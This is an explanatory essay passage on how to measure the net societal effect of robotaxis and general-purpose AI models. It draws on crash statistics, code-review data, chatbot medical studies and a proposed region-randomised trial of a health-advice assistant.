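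Waymo's mileage and crash rates give a rough estimate of how much injuries should have fallen. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that Waymo drove about 36 million driverless miles in San Francisco in the eleven months from June 2025, used here as a rough figure for all of 2025. At Waymo's own crash rates for the city, not corrected for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 164 reported injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 24 for Waymo's cars. The benefit depends on what the rides replaced. The next table assumes one injury per crash.

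| What passengers would otherwise have used | Expected fall in injuries | Chance of a change at least as bad as the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing for every ride | 123 (4.2%) | 4% |
| Private cars for every ride | 64 (2.2%) | 16% |
| Private cars for 47% of the distance, the rest riskless | 17 (0.6%) | 36% |
| No effect on injuries | 0 | 44% |

The totals are weak evidence against the most favourable case and don't distinguish between the others. The 4 percent is too low because it allows only for chance, not for other changes in the city over the two years. For example, Streetsblog reports that total driving in San Francisco has gone up. The city's congestion report suggests that robotaxis contribute to such growth but doesn't measure how much.

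Streetsblog also points out that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. That is more than chance would usually produce, but Waymo can't have caused much of the rise or prevented it. According to Teoh and colleagues, the company drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. At the average American rate of one road death per 80 million miles, even the 2024 mileage corresponds to about a quarter of a death. IIHS reports that across the areas in its study, Waymo drove about 50 million miles while people drove 222 billion. A fleet with 0.02 percent of the driving can't noticeably change the total, however safe or dangerous it is.

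Streetsblog is right that Waymo has not shown a citywide benefit. When asked whether the company had helped any city reduce deaths and serious injuries, a Waymo manager cited its per-mile safety record and its hope of getting people out of their own cars, but gave no evidence of how many had switched. No published study yet seems to estimate the causal effect of robotaxis on injuries across a whole city. At current fleet sizes, a researcher would learn more by measuring the parts of the accounting identity separately than by waiting for the total to change.

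### How long should researchers keep measuring?

The parts also change at different speeds. New Yorkers switched to the subway within months of the congestion charge, but selling a car or moving further from work because commuting has become easier can take years. Unaided detection rates fell within three months in the Polish clinics, but a generation that never learns to drive will take decades to appear. In cancer screening, the MASAI researchers needed two years after each scan to count the cancers it had missed.

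An early measurement can therefore be accurate and still mislead. The French job programme looked good after eight months but much less so later. Barrios and colleagues found that the rise in deaths after ride-hailing launched was, if anything, still growing three years later. Only about a fifth of the papers that Cairncross and colleagues reviewed estimate a long-run effect.

Waiting longer makes the comparison worse, however, because the other cities adopt the technology too. Vancouver was a valuable comparison because it held out for seven years, but that happened by accident. Regulators could plan such comparisons by agreeing with companies, before a launch, on a few cities that will get the technology later, ideally chosen by lot. People in those cities would go without a service that may be safer, which is easier to justify if the company couldn't have served every city at once anyway.

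### What companies would have to publish

All of these methods require knowing how much people use the machine, but most robotaxi companies don't disclose their miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The ride-hailing studies also lacked full usage data. Uber and Lyft declined to give Barrios and colleagues data on drivers and usage, so the researchers used Google searches instead. Anderson and Davis did get trip counts, but Uber's staff decided what to release and scaled the numbers to hide the true totals. The data left out New York and Seattle because those cities publish their own figures, which anyone could have used to work out the scale.

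Teoh and colleagues ask for monthly mileage figures for robotaxis. To measure the whole-system effect, those figures would have to list empty miles separately and come with the dates when service areas and fleet sizes changed. Regular surveys, preferably just after the ride, could show how passengers would otherwise have travelled. The British government has a duty to monitor self-driving vehicles, so it could collect such data from the first day. Hospitals that measure performance with and without the software would also have to follow the patients in both groups.

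Cities would have to improve their own records too. In July 2026, researchers in a programme at Hunter College claimed in a report that Waymo had more serious crashes per mile than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. They retracted the comparison within weeks because city agencies had conflicting data on serious crashes and defined them differently, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

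Companies have fair reasons to keep detailed trip data private, since rivals could use it and it can reveal where individual passengers go. But a public agency could hold the raw data in confidence and let approved researchers analyse it. Researchers could then study every company, including those with bad results.

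## How would a general-purpose AI model be evaluated this way?

We can measure a robotaxi's use in miles because it does one job, but a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, does thousands of jobs that share no natural unit. An evaluator could count users, conversations or messages, but the mix of requests keeps changing. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests. If bad advice does more harm than bad prose, harm per request could have risen without any change in the model. A single message can also be too small a unit because, as OpenAI notes, signs of danger are sometimes spread across many messages that each look ordinary.

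The harms are just as varied. A model might contribute to a missed diagnosis, a security flaw or a fraud, and there is no agreed way to add these up. There is no agreed human benchmark either. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and each alternative has its own risk. Evaluating each major use separately therefore makes sense.

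Robotaxis also reach one city at a time, which leaves other cities for comparison, while companies often release a new model almost everywhere on the same day. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they tested whether programmers at a software company who used AI gained more than their colleagues after each of three new models came out. After the third release, only 36 developers had even one month without AI, so the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. The method also couldn't detect an improvement that reached everybody at once. Rival models further complicate the comparison, because if people without access to one model use another, the comparison shows only the first model's marginal risk.

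### More code, and more mistakes to undo

The same company shows how a rate can fall while a total rises. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The share of pull requests that undid, or reverted, an earlier change fell slightly.

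But the number of reverts rose. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues' model implies 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as without AI and about 1.4 times as many reverts. These figures imply that the revert rate fell by 22 percent (1 − 1.4/1.8), but it would have had to fall by 44 percent (1 − 1/1.8) to keep the number of reverts constant. Across the whole company, which also had more people submitting code, pull requests grew 3.1-fold, so total reverts must have grown by somewhat less than that. AI may not have caused all of this growth. When the researchers compared developers within the same month, the rise in reverts after someone adopted AI was small enough to be due to chance.

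Reverts are also a poor measure of harm, because people revert only the mistakes they catch. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, though AI tools reviewed most of the code by the end. Looser review could let more faults through without raising the revert rate. With no data on outages or security holes, He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. To find the whole-system effect, the company would have to count the failures that reached its customers and estimate how many there would have been without AI.

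### Over a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounted to about 1.2 million people, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of the share. In September 2026, its *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share were the same, the number would be 1.8 million, and the increase would be due entirely to growth in use.

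The estimate depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 percent of messages, a third of the figure for users, although the category used for messages is broader. Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 15 in 10,000 users are at risk, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but also flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among those 10,000 users, it would flag about 13 or 14 people correctly and about 10 by mistake.

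Even a perfect count would show how many people at risk use the service, not how many it harms. People had suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and any service with 800 million users will have many such people among them. The effect of the chatbot is

> **people at risk who use it × (their average risk after using it − their average risk after what they would otherwise have done)**

The second risk is very hard to determine. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Someone reading the transcript of her conversations can't tell whether, without the chatbot, she would have told one of them or nobody.

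OpenAI also estimated that an update had made replies 65 percent less likely to fall short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. By the break-even formula, the number of conversations on these subjects would have to grow 2.9-fold before the number of bad replies returned to its old level. Weekly users have grown only 1.5-fold, so the number of bad replies has probably fallen by nearly half, if the share of users at risk and the quality of the replies have stayed the same since the update.

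That is good news about the replies, but it doesn't show how many lives the update saved. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The measure also leaves out safeguards outside the conversation. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, describes a failure of such safeguards, which could occur even if every reply was good.

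### What do existing evaluations measure?

Researchers have asked for broader evaluations for some years. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes three layers: testing what a model can do, testing what happens when people use it, and assessing its effects on the wider system. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains that the third layer includes effects that appear only at scale, such as political polarisation. In the accounting identity, the first two layers mostly concern the risk of the new use. The third includes everyone else's risk, but the framework gives no method for estimating what would have happened without the model.

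Tests of the first kind are the easiest to run. The doctor Céline Gounder asked the American government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and judged its answers (Gounder, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Benchmarks do this on a larger scale. But a randomised study with 1,298 British participants found that good answers from a chatbot don't guarantee that its users make good decisions.

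Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three AI models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, significantly less often than the other group. The two groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek help.

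Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined closely. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was rightly sent for emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures well. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but only another test with real people could show whether that solves the problem.

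Bean and colleagues chose a good benchmark, because their comparison group did what people would otherwise do. But everyone in the study had to consider a scenario, so the study couldn't show whether access to a chatbot leads people to seek advice more often or to skip a doctor's appointment.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured outcomes for real patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who do much of the work of doctors there, to work with or without an AI model that commented on their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was fewer failures with AI, with a range from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients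 to 1 more. The AI improved the officers' notes and treatment plans, but any effect on patients' health was too small for the trial to establish.

Only 33 deaths and hospital admissions occurred among the 9,691 patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also say that which outcome to use for a general-purpose tool is an open question, since measures specific to one disease miss most of what the tool does. Their trial covered people who had already come to a clinic, so it did not measure any change in how many people came.

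The evidence on displacement is mixed for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. It found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. With 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study could easily have missed a small effect.

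*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less interaction with people and, through that, to lower well-being. If the companionship causes this, it is harmful displacement. But the study did not assign users at random, so the link may arise because people who are already withdrawing from their friends turn to chatbots.

AI companies have the best data on how much people use their models. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside researchers studied samples of its users' conversations. One participant, the AI evaluation group METR, could compare the use of Claude Code before and after a model release. This helps measure exposure but can't show what the use replaced. Anthropic has also found that people's messages tend to become more positive during conversations about personal problems, but without a comparison, we can't tell whether talking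 with a friend would have helped more.

| Evaluation | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gounder's questions | Quality of answers | What people do with them |
| Bean and colleagues | Quality of decisions with AI and with people's usual methods | How often people use it, effects on others |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Outcomes for patients already in care | New and displaced use |
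| The 21-day companion trial | Effect on users over three weeks | Slower effects, effects on others |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Displacement of time with people | Whether the chatbot caused it |
| Anthropic's pilot | Amount and kind of use | Harm, and what the use replaced |

Unlike the experiments on learning with AI, none of these evaluations measures how people cope when the AI is unavailable. To measure the whole-system effect, an evaluator would have to combine several methods in one study.

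### A trial of a health-advice assistant

Suppose a country has 40 regions of 500,000 people each, and its national health service plans to offer an AI assistant that tells people whether to treat a problem at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The health service can launch the assistant region by region because it can require users to register with a home address. A lottery picks 20 regions to get the assistant immediately, and the other 20 wait two years. The regions' borders follow hospital catchment areas so that few patients cross between the two groups, as in a well-designed cluster trial.

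The main outcome has to include harm from too little care and from too much. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the urgency of medical problems, distinguishes advice that is too relaxed, which can delay needed care, from advice that is too cautious, which adds avoidable demand. The trial therefore counts a resident as seriously harmed if they die or need intensive care because of a condition that doctors can usually treat in time, or if they suffer a serious complication of a test or treatment. The researchers take these cases from hospital and death records for every resident, including those who never use the assistant.

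Non-users matter because they share hospitals with users. If 150,000 people in a region each use the assistant twice a year, and it needlessly sends them to an emergency department in 2 percent of those uses, that adds 6,000 visits a year. In a region that normally has 200,000 visits a year, this is a 3 percent increase, and everyone may wait longer.

To measure new use and replaced care, the assistant asks a random sample of users what they would have done without it, before giving them any advice. The researchers then check records to see what care these users received over the next two weeks. Cotte and colleagues similarly compared intended and actual care for an AI symptom checker and found that the checker led to more appropriate use of care, according to Xi (2026) in 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies.

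People may misjudge what they would have done without the assistant, so the researchers also compare total visits between the two groups of regions. If users' answers imply that the assistant replaced 50,000 visits to family doctors but visits fell by only 20,000, either the answers are wrong or other patients took the freed-up appointments.

The trial tests unaided skill every six months in both groups of regions. Doctors and nurses sort new sets of cases by urgency without AI, because they may lose practice if the assistant has already sorted their patients. A random sample of residents does the same with scenarios like those that Bean and colleagues used, in which 43 percent of answers about where to seek help were right. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 43 to 38 percent would require about 1,500 people in each group, and somewhat more because people in the same region tend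 to be alike.

The service also needs a plan for outages. At 300,000 consultations a year in each of 20 regions, the assistant handles about 16,000 a day in total. If a third of those people phone a nurse when it fails, the nurses get more than 5,000 extra calls in a day. The service should arrange reserve staff before the launch and rehearse switching to them. It should also send each software update to half the regions a week before the rest, so that a bad update doesn't reach them all at once. During any outage, the researchers record calls, emergency visits and serious harm. They use these records and the skill tests to estimate the last term of the accounting identity.

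### How long should it run, and when should it stop?

The length of the trial depends on how common serious harm is. Suppose it affects 1,000 people a year in each region. If researchers compare the two years before the launch with the two years after it, chance alone makes the change in one region vary by about 3 percent. If real differences between regions add another 4 percent, the combined variation is about 5 percent. With 20 regions in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.6 percent. The trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.5 percent change in serious harm.

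An independent committee checks the results every six months. It suspends the assistant if serious harm is higher in the regions that have it than in the comparison regions by more than twice the margin of error. Over four checks, this rule has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of suspending an assistant that does no harm. At the first check the margin is about 2 percent, so the committee would suspend the assistant only if serious harm were more than 4 percent higher, or some 400 additional people seriously harmed among 10 million. A stricter rule would detect harm sooner but would also suspend more assistants that were doing good.

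If the committee finds a specific dangerous fault, it should act before the totals are in. For example, if the assistant tells people with signs of a stroke to rest at home, the service should switch off that kind of advice everywhere until engineers have fixed the fault. Deciding whether the assistant caused a particular death is harder. Lehner and Yeo warn that experts who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how well an unaided doctor would have done. Reviewers should therefore see neither the outcome nor the assistant's advice until they have judged what an unaided doctor would have advised.

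After two years the waiting regions get the assistant too, unless the trial has found that it does more harm than good. The researchers continue the skill tests and the count of serious harm for at least another three years. Once all the regions have the assistant, the researchers can only compare those that got it earlier with those that got it later, which still gives some evidence on effects that build up slowly.

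### What could this trial not detect?

This evaluation could easily miss a moderate effect. In the 20 regions with the assistant, a 4.5 percent difference in serious harm is 900 people a year. If 30 percent of residents use the assistant and it affects only them, it would have to change their risk by 15 percent to produce that difference, assuming they otherwise have the same risk as everyone else.

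People in the trial's comparison regions would also have access to chatbots already. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. If people in the comparison regions do the same, the trial measures what the assistant adds to existing AI rather than the total effect of AI on health. It can't detect changes that reach every region either, such as medical schools teaching less diagnosis because students expect to have AI. The service would probably replace the underlying model several times in two years, so the result would describe a series of models, most of which would no longer be in use.

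The most serious gap in this kind of evaluation is that it can miss rare catastrophes. If none happens in two years, we can rule out with 95 percent confidence only those that would occur more than about 1.5 times a year. Suppose the assistant prevents 1,800 cases of serious harm a year across the country, but each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a failure that seriously harms 36,000 people. The failure would cause an average of 1,800 cases a year, canceling the whole benefit, but there is about a 90 percent chance that it would not occur in two years.

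A longer trial wouldn't solve the problem for the most capable general-purpose models. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the disease would spread to the comparison regions too, so the difference in harm between the two groups could be close to zero. Developers have to look for dangers like this before release by testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
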